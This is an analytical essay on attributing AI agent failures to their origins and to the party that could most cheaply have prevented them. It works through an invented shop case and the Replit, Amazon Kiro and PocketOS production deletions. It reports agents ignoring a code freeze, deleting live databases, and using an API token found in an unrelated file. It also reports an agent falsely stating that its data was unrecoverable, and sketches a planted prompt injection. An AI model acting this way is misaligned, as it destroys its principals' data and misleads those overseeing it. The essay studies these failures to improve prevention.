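# Does classifying AI agent failures by origin tell us who could have prevented them?

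## The four origins, the parties, and what counts as cheap prevention

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, acting through tools, accounts or machines. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and tidy databases. Sometimes an agent deletes data its owner needed or passes private information to a stranger. Investigators usually trace such a failure to a kind of flaw, called its origin. Four origins cover most of their accounts: a flawed specification, flawed learned generalisation, a software fault, and adversarial compromise.

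Classifying failures by origin matters because people act on the classification. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), operators who misattribute a failure may retrain a model when they needed to quarantine its stored memory, or blame a user's instruction when the decisive input came from untrusted data. So people can plausibly use the origin to decide what to repair. It is much less clear that they can use it to identify who could have prevented the harm, and checking this requires definitions that don't assume the answer.

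In an invented case, the owner of a small online shop asks an agent to clear duplicate entries out of the customer database overnight. By morning, 4,000 records of real customers with open orders are gone. The log shows one well-formed delete command, which the agent issued from the shop's own account.

Any of four causes could have produced that log. The owner may have written "delete every record that shares an email address with another", forgetting that families share addresses. The instruction may have been fine, but the model had learned from tidy practice databases that records with the same name belong to one customer. A bug in the program that passes instructions to the model may have cut off the owner's second sentence, which protected customers with open orders. Or a stranger may have typed an instruction into an order's delivery notes for any AI system that read it to wipe the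 table.

### Testing for an origin

We can tell these explanations apart with a counterfactual test, in which we repair one suspected cause, leave the others unchanged, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Each origin needs a different repair.

- A flawed specification is present when the instructions, objective or reward asked for or allowed the harmful act, so that a faithful follower would also have caused it. The repair is to rewrite the instruction to say what its author meant. A quick check is to imagine handing the original sentence to a careful clerk. If the clerk deletes the families too, the sentence was at fault.
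- Flawed learned generalisation is present when the instructions were adequate, but what the model had learned in training led it to act wrongly in this situation. The repair is to keep the instruction, the code and the data, and swap in a model that has learned the right behaviour for such cases.
- A software fault is present when ordinary code around the model did not do what its authors intended. The repair is to make the code work as designed, so that the owner's second sentence arrives.
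- Adversarial compromise is present when someone deliberately supplied content or a component that turned the agent against its user or owner. The repair is to take the planted material out. The line in the delivery notes is a prompt injection: instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, which the agent then follows.

The first two of these come from research on accidents in machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong. In one group, the designer had chosen an objective that leads to harm even under perfect learning. For example, a fictional cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. In another group, the objective was right, but the training data was too limited or badly chosen, or the model was too simple for the job. (A middle group covered cases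 where the right objective is impractical to check often.) *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named a related split between outer and inner alignment, and those terms are still used. Outer alignment concerns the gap between what the programmers want and the objective they train on, and inner alignment the gap between that training objective and the one the trained system actually pursues, if it pursues one at all. For example, if every door in a training maze happens to be red, a system rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red things instead, and nobody can tell until it meets a blue door.

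*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that comes close to running the generalisation test. An agent in a small grid world gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always present in the 25-step training episodes, and agents trained this way kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The researchers then kept the reward the same but lengthened the training episodes to 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters. The habit disappeared, so the fault was not in the reward.

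The categories of software fault and compromise come less from academic research than from everyday debugging and computer security. They entered the discussion of agents because an agent is a model wrapped in ordinary programs and exposed to other people's text. The meaning of "specification" also broadened, from a reward written by engineers in the earlier research to include, for an agent, a sentence typed by a shop owner.

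### Several tests can succeed at once

The test can find more than one origin for the same failure. Suppose that, in the invented case, a bug now drops the order history from what the model receives, so every customer looks inactive. The owner had also written "if any order data is missing, stop and ask me", but the model went ahead anyway. With the bug fixed, the agent would have seen the open orders and left those customers alone. With a model that had learned to stop when told to, the agent would have asked the owner. Either repair alone would have saved the records, so the case has two origins, and the facts couldn't settle which of them was the real cause.

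The opposite also happens, when neither repair works alone. Suppose the owner wrote the careless sentence about shared email addresses, a stranger planted the line in the delivery notes, and either would have been enough to cause the deletion of the same 4,000 records. Testing each repair separately would then miss both flaws, because the records are saved only if the sentence is rewritten and the planted line is removed.

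The coding rule is therefore to record every origin whose repair would have prevented the harm, alone or as a necessary part of a joint repair, and to rank none of them first. Much of the literature is compatible with this rule. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states that a badly specified goal and a badly generalised one can occur in the same scenario. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* goes further. It acknowledges that rewards and learned tendencies both contribute to every action, and proposes measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent a misbehaviour. Studies that count cases often need one label for each, though. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), two labelers read summaries of reports on 199 agent incidents and chose the best-fitting root cause for each. This makes the totals add up but leaves out any second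 cause.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that researchers already define the decisive step of a failed run counterfactually, as the earliest step whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. But most then label that step by reading the transcript, without testing whether correcting it changes the outcome. They argue that such a label cannot show whether the step caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

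To run the test properly, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) built a simulated back office for an online retailer that could restore the exact state before any step of a failed run. Canale and Soulis replaced one action, let the same agent continue five times, and counted the successes. They then did the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try without help. A repair's score is the success rate with the replacement action minus the success rate with the original. This score doesn't single out the cause of a failure, because several repairs can work equally well, and Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause.

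Outsiders can almost never run this test on a real incident. They have to imagine the result from a postmortem, an account of the incident and its causes that usually comes from the organisation involved. Their verdict is only as reliable as that account, so "the evidence is inconclusive" has to be an allowed answer.

### A missing safeguard is not an origin

In the shop's case, the agent's account had permission to delete anything in the database. Narrowing that permission would also have saved the records, so by the counterfactual test alone, the broad permission looks like a fifth origin.

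Repairing an origin changes what the agent tries to do, whereas with a narrower permission the agent sends the same delete command and the database rejects it. A safeguard is a barrier that limits harm whatever the origin, such as a narrow permission, a confirmation step, a delayed deletion or a separate backup. Any of these might have protected the shop in all four stories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same property when it proposes access control and monitoring as a second line of defence that should hold even if the model itself is misaligned.

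So an over-broad permission counts as a missing safeguard and never as an origin. Although the owner made the deletion possible by granting the permission, this is not a flawed specification, because a specification is what someone told the agent to do or leave alone, while a permission is what the system lets it do. The other borderline case is a safeguard that someone built and a bug disabled. That counts as a software fault rather than a missing safeguard, because the code failed to do what its authors intended.

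Other schemes define their categories differently. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as a chain of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and lists excessive tool access among the contextual factors. Investigators using its scheme file each factor in the category that best suggests a remedy. In its example of a prompt injection, weak input filtering is a system factor and the malicious web page is a contextual one, and different parties can act on each. This seems to me a sensible priority for investigators, but it would spoil a test of whether origins predict who could have prevented a failure. If "the permission was too broad" counted as an origin, whoever granted the permission would be the preventer by definition, and the prediction could hardly fail.

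### The parties

Five parties could have acted in the shop's case. The model developer is the company that trained the model. The agent maker built the clean-up product around that model, including the harness, which is the code that gives the model its instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. The deployer is the person or organisation that set the agent to work and gave it access, in this case the shop. The user is whoever typed the instruction. In a small shop the owner is both deployer and user, but in a large firm the user may be an employee who didn't choose the product or its permissions. The infrastructure provider is the company whose service, database or interface the agent acted on.

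Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a market with much the same layers, in which agent providers mostly obtain their models from separate model providers. One company can fill several roles and is then responsible for each. The list of parties excludes attackers because knowing that they could always have prevented the harm without any effort, by not attacking, doesn't help anyone design a system.

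### Who is the cheapest preventer?

The idea of looking for the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply comes from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, defined this "cheapest cost avoider" with a thought experiment. If the cost of accidents were placed on an arbitrary person, that person would be willing to pay someone to behave differently. The cheapest cost avoider is the party most worth "bribing", because a change in that party's behaviour would reduce the costs the most.

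Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) turned this into a question for courts in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of their article on strict liability. The court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. It does not have to work out for itself whether a precaution was worth its cost. If one party knows more but another is better able to act, the court has to weigh the two advantages.

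Their example of a warning applies well to agents. Suppose a product very rarely causes a user to lose a leg, and the manufacturer discloses this on the label. The warning does little for users who cannot tell whether they are at risk and have no good substitute. The manufacturer can look for a safer product, or for a test that identifies the people at risk, so it remains the cheapest avoider. A notice that an agent "can make mistakes" leaves a shop owner in much the same position as those users. Gabison and Xian similarly argue that users may be badly placed to spot a defect in an agent, and may be unable to change how it works even if they do.

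For an agent incident, the cheapest preventer is the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, given only what it could have known beforehand. For example, any database company could have known that customers sometimes delete things by accident, even though none could have foreseen this shop's particular instruction.

The answer also depends on how far back one looks. Anderson, in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, argues that the economic analysis of accidents never settled which choices to hold fixed. He retells a dispute about lawnmowers that throw up stones. Richard Posner objected to Calabresi's approach, arguing that the operator can pick up the stones and that making the manufacturer pay removes the incentive to do so. Anderson replies that Posner was looking at the short run and Calabresi at the long run, and that only facts about the costs can decide between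 them. Only the shop could have done anything on the night of the deletion, but all five parties could have acted over the preceding year. The longer view suits the question here, provided that we count the full cost of slow and expensive remedies.

### Putting numbers on a precaution

The usual formula for whether a precaution was worth taking comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and went down with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and had he been aboard he could have called for help in time to save her. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent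 when

B < P × L.

The barge's owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking and two other companies bore the rest, so even the case that introduced the formula had more than one party who could have done better. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis, applies the formula to AI agents, with B as the burden of measures such as content filters, guardrails and human oversight.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it helps to restate the formula. If a precaution lowers the probability of harm from P to P′, its cost per dollar of expected harm avoided is

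B / ((P − P′) × L).

Below 1, the precaution is worth taking.

Here is the shop again, with invented figures throughout. Losing the records costs a shop $200,000, and without precautions this happens to 2 percent of shops a year, so the expected loss is $4,000 per shop per year. There are three possible remedies:

- The model developer retrains the model, for $3 million a year in total. This halves the risk.
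- Each shop has an employee confirm every bulk deletion, for $1,500 a year in staff time. This stops three quarters of the losses, since people sometimes approve without reading.
- The database company delays every deletion by a week, for $40,000 a year in total plus $100 per shop for storage. This saves the records nine times out of ten.

The table gives the cost per dollar of expected harm avoided, depending on how many shops the remedy covers.

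| Remedy | Harm avoided per shop | 1 shop | 1,000 shops | 100,000 shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (model developer) | $2,000 | 1,500 | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| Confirmation step (deployer) | $3,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delayed deletion (infrastructure provider) | $3,600 | 11.14 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

For a single shop, only the confirmation step is worth its cost. That cost grows with every shop that adopts the step, while the cost of a delayed deletion hardly grows, so with 24 or more shops the delay costs less per dollar of harm avoided. Retraining is worth its cost only if more than 1,500 shops share it. Calabresi and Hirschoff make the same adjustment in a footnote, where a $100 device that would also prevent nine other accidents of equal size costs $10 per accident.

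At 100,000 shops, retraining has the lowest ratio, but the model developer is not the cheapest preventer because the delay leaves each shop with a lower total of expected loss and prevention cost. With retraining, each shop has an expected loss of $2,000, or $2,030 including its share of the cost. With the delay, the expected loss is $400 and the total is about $500. The aim in accident economics is to minimise this total, so we should compare totals when remedies differ a lot in how much harm they leave behind. Retraining would still be worth adding to the delay, since it would avoid another $200 per shop for $30.

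The origin affects this calculation only through my assumption that half the losses come from flawed learned generalisation, which is why retraining halves the risk.

If every loss came from a bug in the harness, retraining would prevent almost none of them. The figures for the two safeguards would barely change, because a safeguard works regardless of a failure's origin.

### The prediction rule

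The claim that an origin identifies the preventer can now take a form that cases could contradict. The rule predicts the cheapest preventer from the origin alone:

- a flawed specification points to whoever wrote the instruction or the reward;
- flawed learned generalisation points to the model developer;
- a software fault points to the owner of the code;
- adversarial compromise points to whoever controlled the point of entry.

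The prediction must come before anyone examines what the remedies cost. It is a hit if the party it names is the cheapest preventer, and a miss if another party is. A case with two origins may yield two names. If one of them is the cheapest preventer, the prediction counts as only a partial hit, because a rule can always include the right party by naming enough of them.

With 1,000 shops on the same database service, the rule picks out the wrong party in all four versions of the invented case: the owner for the careless sentence, the model developer for the confusion over names, the agent maker for the lost instruction, and the shop, which ran the order form, for the planted note. The database company could have prevented the loss most cheaply every time, though the invented prices guarantee that result. Real incidents don't come with known prices, and the best available evidence of what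 a remedy would have cost is usually what the companies changed afterwards and how quickly.

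## Replit and Amazon Kiro: two production failures that their companies explained differently

In 2025, coding agents destroyed part of a live system at both Replit and Amazon. Programmers call the live system "production" to distinguish it from the development copy they use for testing. Replit's chief executive blamed the company's own agent, while Amazon attributed its outage to user error. Both companies then added barriers between agents and production, so we can ask whether a company's explanation or its repair better indicates who could have prevented the harm.

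### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a service that builds software from plain-language requests, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using Replit's agent to build an app for that community. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which makes Anthropic the model developer. Replit was both agent maker and infrastructure provider, since it supplied the database as well as the agent. Lemkin was both deployer and user.

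Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without his permission. According to his company's account, published by SaaStr, he warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters. But in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he mentions the eleven warnings in connection with a 4,000-record database of fictional people that the agent had created. The accounts agree that he stated the freeze, but it isn't certain how often. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and Replit had no switch that would have stopped the agent from making changes.

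On 18 July Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the production database, with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned empty results. The agent then said that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried one anyway, and by 19 July he had his data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that rollbacks covered database changes, but SaaStr found that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the case as real data loss, which is right, although the loss was temporary.

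On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit doesn't appear to have published the postmortem, but its engineers had started separating development databases from production ones over the weekend. Masad also announced better rollbacks, and Fortune (2025) reported a "planning-only" mode that would let users talk to the agent without risking their code.

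The separation is the change that would have saved Lemkin's data. Until then, an app under development and its live version shared one database. SaaStr says it had never imagined this arrangement, but other users knew about it. In a Replit forum thread, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, someone replied that separate databases would be ideal but that Replit did not directly allow them. By January 2025, some users had worked around this by connecting a second database from an outside supplier. Replit could therefore have known about the problem at least six months before the deletion.

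Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the new arrangement was in beta that July. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the agent reads production through a read-only copy, so the same destructive command would now normally hit test data. The change made Replit somewhat less convenient for users. In another thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, someone finds the two databases "a little annoying" and asks how to go back.

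### What an agent's explanation of itself is worth

Much of what people know about the deletion comes from the agent's own output. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked it, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a reply that nearly repeats his words: "I deleted the entire database without permission". Further questions produced the statement that the agent had "panicked instead of thinking" and a severity score of 95 out of 100. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support team.

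Such output can be right about events that someone can check. For example, the agent's admission included record counts that SaaStr, which owned the data, later repeated. The agent's stated reason for the deletion is much weaker evidence, because a language model asked why it did something writes a new passage based on the conversation so far, including any accusations. The model can read the commands it issued earlier, but anyone with the log can do the same. Sarkar (2024) proposed the word "exoplanations" for these passages because they come from outside the output they explain and offer no deeper insight into it.

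The agent's other statements are a further reason for doubt. It said just as definitely that the data could not be recovered, which was false. It also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", although Lemkin had been building with Replit for about nine days.

An October 2026 experiment suggests that a humble explanation deserves no more trust than a defiant one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes how six frontier models matched written answers to their writers' ages, then were told the correct ages and asked for an explanation, 603 times in all. One model's explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of its 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". That model also relied on stereotypes more than any other in its judgments. Guessing ages is very different from managing a database, but the result shows that a model can readily describe its own error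 and still be the one most prone to it.

A self-explanation is better treated as a prediction. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to describe themselves accurately, argues that a model's description of its behaviour is meaningful only if it predicts what the model does. If empty query results did trigger the deletion, the same agent should delete data more often when its queries come back empty than when they don't. Replit could have tested this by replaying the run under both conditions, in the manner of Canale and Soulis, but without such a test the agent's explanation that it panicked is a guess.

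### Which origin fits the Replit case?

The specification seems to have been adequate, because a careful clerk told to change nothing without permission would not have deleted the database. But Lemkin never published his exact prompts, as The Stack notes, so we can't rule out a later message that seemed to lift the freeze.

The evidence better supports flawed learned generalisation. A model that had learned to stop and ask in such a situation would have left the data alone. The Register also reports that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin posted about how hard a freeze was to enforce, so this looks like a tendency rather than a single slip.

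A software fault is possible but less likely. The shared database was a missing safeguard rather than a software fault, because Replit had designed the product that way. A bug in the harness could have dropped the freeze instruction before it reached the model. However, according to Tom's Hardware, the agent's admission included the phrase "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". If that was Lemkin's wording, the model had the instruction soon after the deletion, and probably during it too.

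Nobody has reported any planted content, so there is no case for adversarial compromise.

### The Kiro outage

Kiro is Amazon's coding agent. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro make changes to a live system. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, then failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did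 not need it.

This last detail changed as other writers repeated it. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) describes the two-person approval as a requirement that normally applies to Kiro itself, and Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" it. The difference matters for classifying the failure's origin, because "bypassed" suggests that the agent got around a working control, whereas in The Decoder's version there was no control to get around.

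Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited, said no customers had inquired about it, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. The company had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it otherwise. So someone had either changed that setting or approved the deletion, and Amazon has not disclosed which. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, never shared it publicly.

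The Financial Times and Amazon disagree less about the events than the headlines suggest. Both describe an engineer with too much access, and Amazon never disputes in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted the environment. They disagree about whether to call the agent's action a cause, and about a second outage. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two outages, while Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

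Amazon's comparison with other tools is in effect a counterfactual test, but it shows only that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. To clear the model, we would need to know that an engineer given the same task would have done so. The Verge's writer guesses that people rarely scrap and rebuild a system to make one change, which I find plausible.

The four tests are less conclusive for Kiro than for Replit. If the press account is accurate, a model that had learned to try a smaller repair first would have avoided the outage, which supports classifying the failure as flawed learned generalisation. But Wang and colleagues say only that Kiro was assigned to fix a bug, and nobody has published the instruction. If an engineer asked for a clean rebuild without realising that customers depended on the system, the specification was flawed.

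The misconfigured role was a missing safeguard. It would be a software fault only if the permission system had malfunctioned, but Amazon says the role was set incorrectly. There is no sign of an attacker.

### Do the labels or the fixes say more?

At both companies, an agent with write access to production used it destructively. Replit blamed the agent, while Amazon blamed the user. Outside classifiers don't settle who was at fault. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), contradicts Amazon by calling the Kiro outage a "malfunction" of the AI system.

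The companies' different customers may partly explain why their accounts differ. Replit promotes its product to people who can't program, so it could hardly blame a customer for failing to separate his databases. Amazon sells Kiro to professional developers. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS stresses that users configure which actions Kiro can take. Blaming "user error" places the fault outside the product, even though the user was an Amazon engineer.

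The repairs are much more alike. Replit cut the agent's connection to live data. AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder argues that adding such measures only afterwards fits poorly with the user-error explanation. I don't think it does, because a second reviewer can catch an engineer's mistakes as well as an agent's. For the same reason, the repair doesn't show which of them was at fault.

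Replit was able to act without any change to Anthropic's models. It began its repair within about two days of Lemkin's report, which suggests that at least a first version was feasible. SaaStr noticed that the changes still didn't enforce a freeze. The agent could keep ignoring an instruction to freeze, but the live data would be safe anyway.

Repairs are still imperfect evidence of who could have prevented a failure. A company fixes what it controls, and bad publicity can push it into expensive measures. Replit's quick response shows that Replit had a workable remedy, but not that Anthropic lacked one.

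After a later run of outages on its retail website in March 2026, Amazon said that only one had involved AI and that the cause was a user error which its systems had allowed to spread too far, Fortune (2026) reported. An internal document had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but according to CNBC the reference to AI was removed before the meeting to discuss it. Although the label was disputed and changed even within the company, Amazon again responded with more human review (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

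### Which team at Amazon could act?

Naming the company that could have prevented the failure is informative for Replit, because another company had trained the models. It tells us very little about Kiro, because Amazon made the agent, deployed it and ran the service that failed, and its employee was the user. At PocketOS, another business whose production data an agent deleted, several separate companies could have acted. Since Amazon could have prevented the Kiro failure under almost any theory of the cause, it is more useful to ask which team at Amazon could have done so.

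At least three groups could have acted to prevent the failure. The engineer's own team could have kept Kiro's authorisation prompt in place for this system. The Kiro product team could have made the agent require confirmation before deleting anything in production, whatever the user's settings. Whoever controls access to production could have required a second approval for all changes, the remedy AWS chose.

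Correcting the engineer's role would have taken minutes, but somebody first had to know it was wrong, and checking every role in a company of that size for similar mistakes is a bigger job. A general approval rule works without that knowledge, but it takes a colleague's time for each change. For some agents, that may not be much time. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the team running Kiro's servers uses to diagnose alarms. Because 96.9 percent of the agent's tool calls only read data, requiring approval for the rest would interrupt about three calls in a hundred. The share would be higher for a coding agent, which makes more changes. On this evidence, the group that governs production access could probably have prevented the failure with the least effort, though Amazon has published nothing about how much work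 its new rule adds.

### Coding the two cases

| | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported origin | Flawed learned generalisation (probable) | Flawed learned generalisation (tentative); flawed specification possible |
| Missing safeguard | Separate production database | Second approval; narrower role |
| Main fix, and who made it | Separate databases, by Replit | Mandatory peer review, by AWS |
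| Other cheap fixes | A second database from an outside supplier (Lemkin) | Authorisation prompt kept on (engineer's team); compulsory confirmation of deletions (Kiro team) |
| Party the rule names | Anthropic | Developer of the model Kiro was running |
| Cheapest preventer | Replit | Group governing production access at AWS |
| Prediction | Miss | Probable miss |

Lemkin's option cost little, but it required him to know that his app had only one database. Replit knew this about every app it hosted and could spread the cost of a remedy over all of them. It was therefore better placed to weigh the risk and to act. Lemkin was better placed to shorten the outage, since he could have read the guide to rollbacks in a few minutes.

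Replit counts as a miss only if the freeze instruction reached the model. If a bug in the harness had dropped the instruction, the origin would be a software fault, and the rule would correctly identify Replit as the owner of the code. For Kiro, if the origin were a flawed specification, the rule would identify the engineer who wrote the instruction. That would look like a hit if we counted Amazon as a single party, but the rule would still have identified the wrong team.

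## PocketOS: one deletion, several parties with a cheap fix

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. This time each role belonged to a different company. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor supplied the agent built around it. PocketOS was the deployer, and Railway, which hosted the database, was the infrastructure provider.

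### The deletion and the recovery

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. In his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to another company's service, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single delete request, and within nine seconds the production data was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

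The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were waiting for cars at rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Cooper's team restored everything within 30 minutes once the two men were in direct contact, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday.

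Railway published its reply on Tuesday. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any. The delete request had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. So PocketOS had an outage and a great deal of manual work, but lost no data permanently. Most of the outage was spent finding out that a copy existed.

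The two accounts agree about the delete request but differ about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access possible. In the same post, Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

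Using one of Railway's narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. Those tokens are limited in where they work, but Crane wanted limits on what a token can do. A token for managing a live service's domains presumably needs access to the production project, and Railway describes no limit that would stop it from deleting a volume there.

### Mistakes in later accounts

Anyone classifying this incident from press reports could easily get the parties wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, incorrectly writes that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic", which would make one company both model developer and agent maker. Leib incorrectly calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor", which would make Railway the agent maker.

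Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a September retelling, also changes the events. In it, the agent finds an AWS key, deletes the database and then looks for the backups. Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token and one request. Adding a search for backups is the more serious error, because it presents a weakness in Railway's storage as a second destructive decision by the model. Smith then explains how a security vendor's product would have flagged the AWS key, so this claim about prevention depends on a credential that wasn't involved.

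Incident databases also differ in their accounts of the deletion. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes it to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task" and lists significant data loss, although Crane had announced the data recovery a day before the entry's date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* includes both the broadly scoped token and the recovery.

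### Which origin fits?

The evidence best supports classifying this failure as flawed learned generalisation. Crane doesn't quote the instruction he gave, but he and Railway agree that nobody asked for a deletion. A careful clerk who had trouble logging in to a test system would not take a key from an unrelated file and use it to delete storage, as the agent did.

Crane also says the agent broke every safety rule it had, citing the "confession" he asked it to write. The only rule quoted there in full forbids destructive "git commands", which control a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule was narrower than Crane implies, though a careful person would hardly have needed a rule to avoid the deletion. The agent's statement that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging is no better evidence of a cause than the Replit agent's statement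 that it had panicked.

A software fault is harder to rule out, because Cooper's first response was that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". If Railway's engineers had meant to protect this route and failed, the origin would be a software fault, and the prediction rule would correctly name Railway as the owner of the code. But Railway's documentation described the deletion as permanent, and Abdelwahab said the API had always carried out such requests at once, so the missing delay was a missing safeguard.

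Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production systems. Nobody has said publicly whether those guardrails were active on his project or whether they should have caught this request. There is no sign that an attacker was involved.

### What each party could have done

Wang and colleagues classify the case as "no timely intervention", and nine seconds is too short for a person watching the screen to react. A remedy therefore had to block the request or make the deletion reversible. None of the companies has published how much work its remedy would have taken, so the effort estimates in this table are rough.

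| Party and remedy | Effort | Others protected | Was the risk knowable? | Enough on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: train the model to ask before using a credential it finds | High | Users of the model, on any host | Yes | Only if the model does so reliably |
| Cursor: require approval for destructive requests | Moderate, plus users' time | All Cursor users | Yes | Yes, if the filter catches the request and the user reads it |
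| PocketOS: keep the token where the agent can't read it | Minutes | None | Partly | Yes |
| PocketOS: make frequent backups with another provider | Hours, plus storage | None | Yes | Limits the loss, but not the interruption |
| Railway: limit tokens by type of operation | Fairly high | All Railway customers | Yes | Yes |
| Railway: delay deletions sent through the API | Low | All Railway customers | Yes | Yes, apart from a short interruption |

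Anthropic and Cursor both had warning. In March 2026, Nolan's *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* reported that Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, had destroyed engineer Alexey Grigorev's live database. Crane cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged a "critical bug" in December 2025 in a mode meant to restrain the agent. In that case, a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message but ran more commands.

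A confirmation step in Cursor would still have been difficult to design well. The agent deleted the volume with a general-purpose command for sending web requests, which programmers often use for harmless tasks. Cursor would have to recognise dangerous requests from their content, or ask users to confirm every request and rely on them to keep reading the questions.

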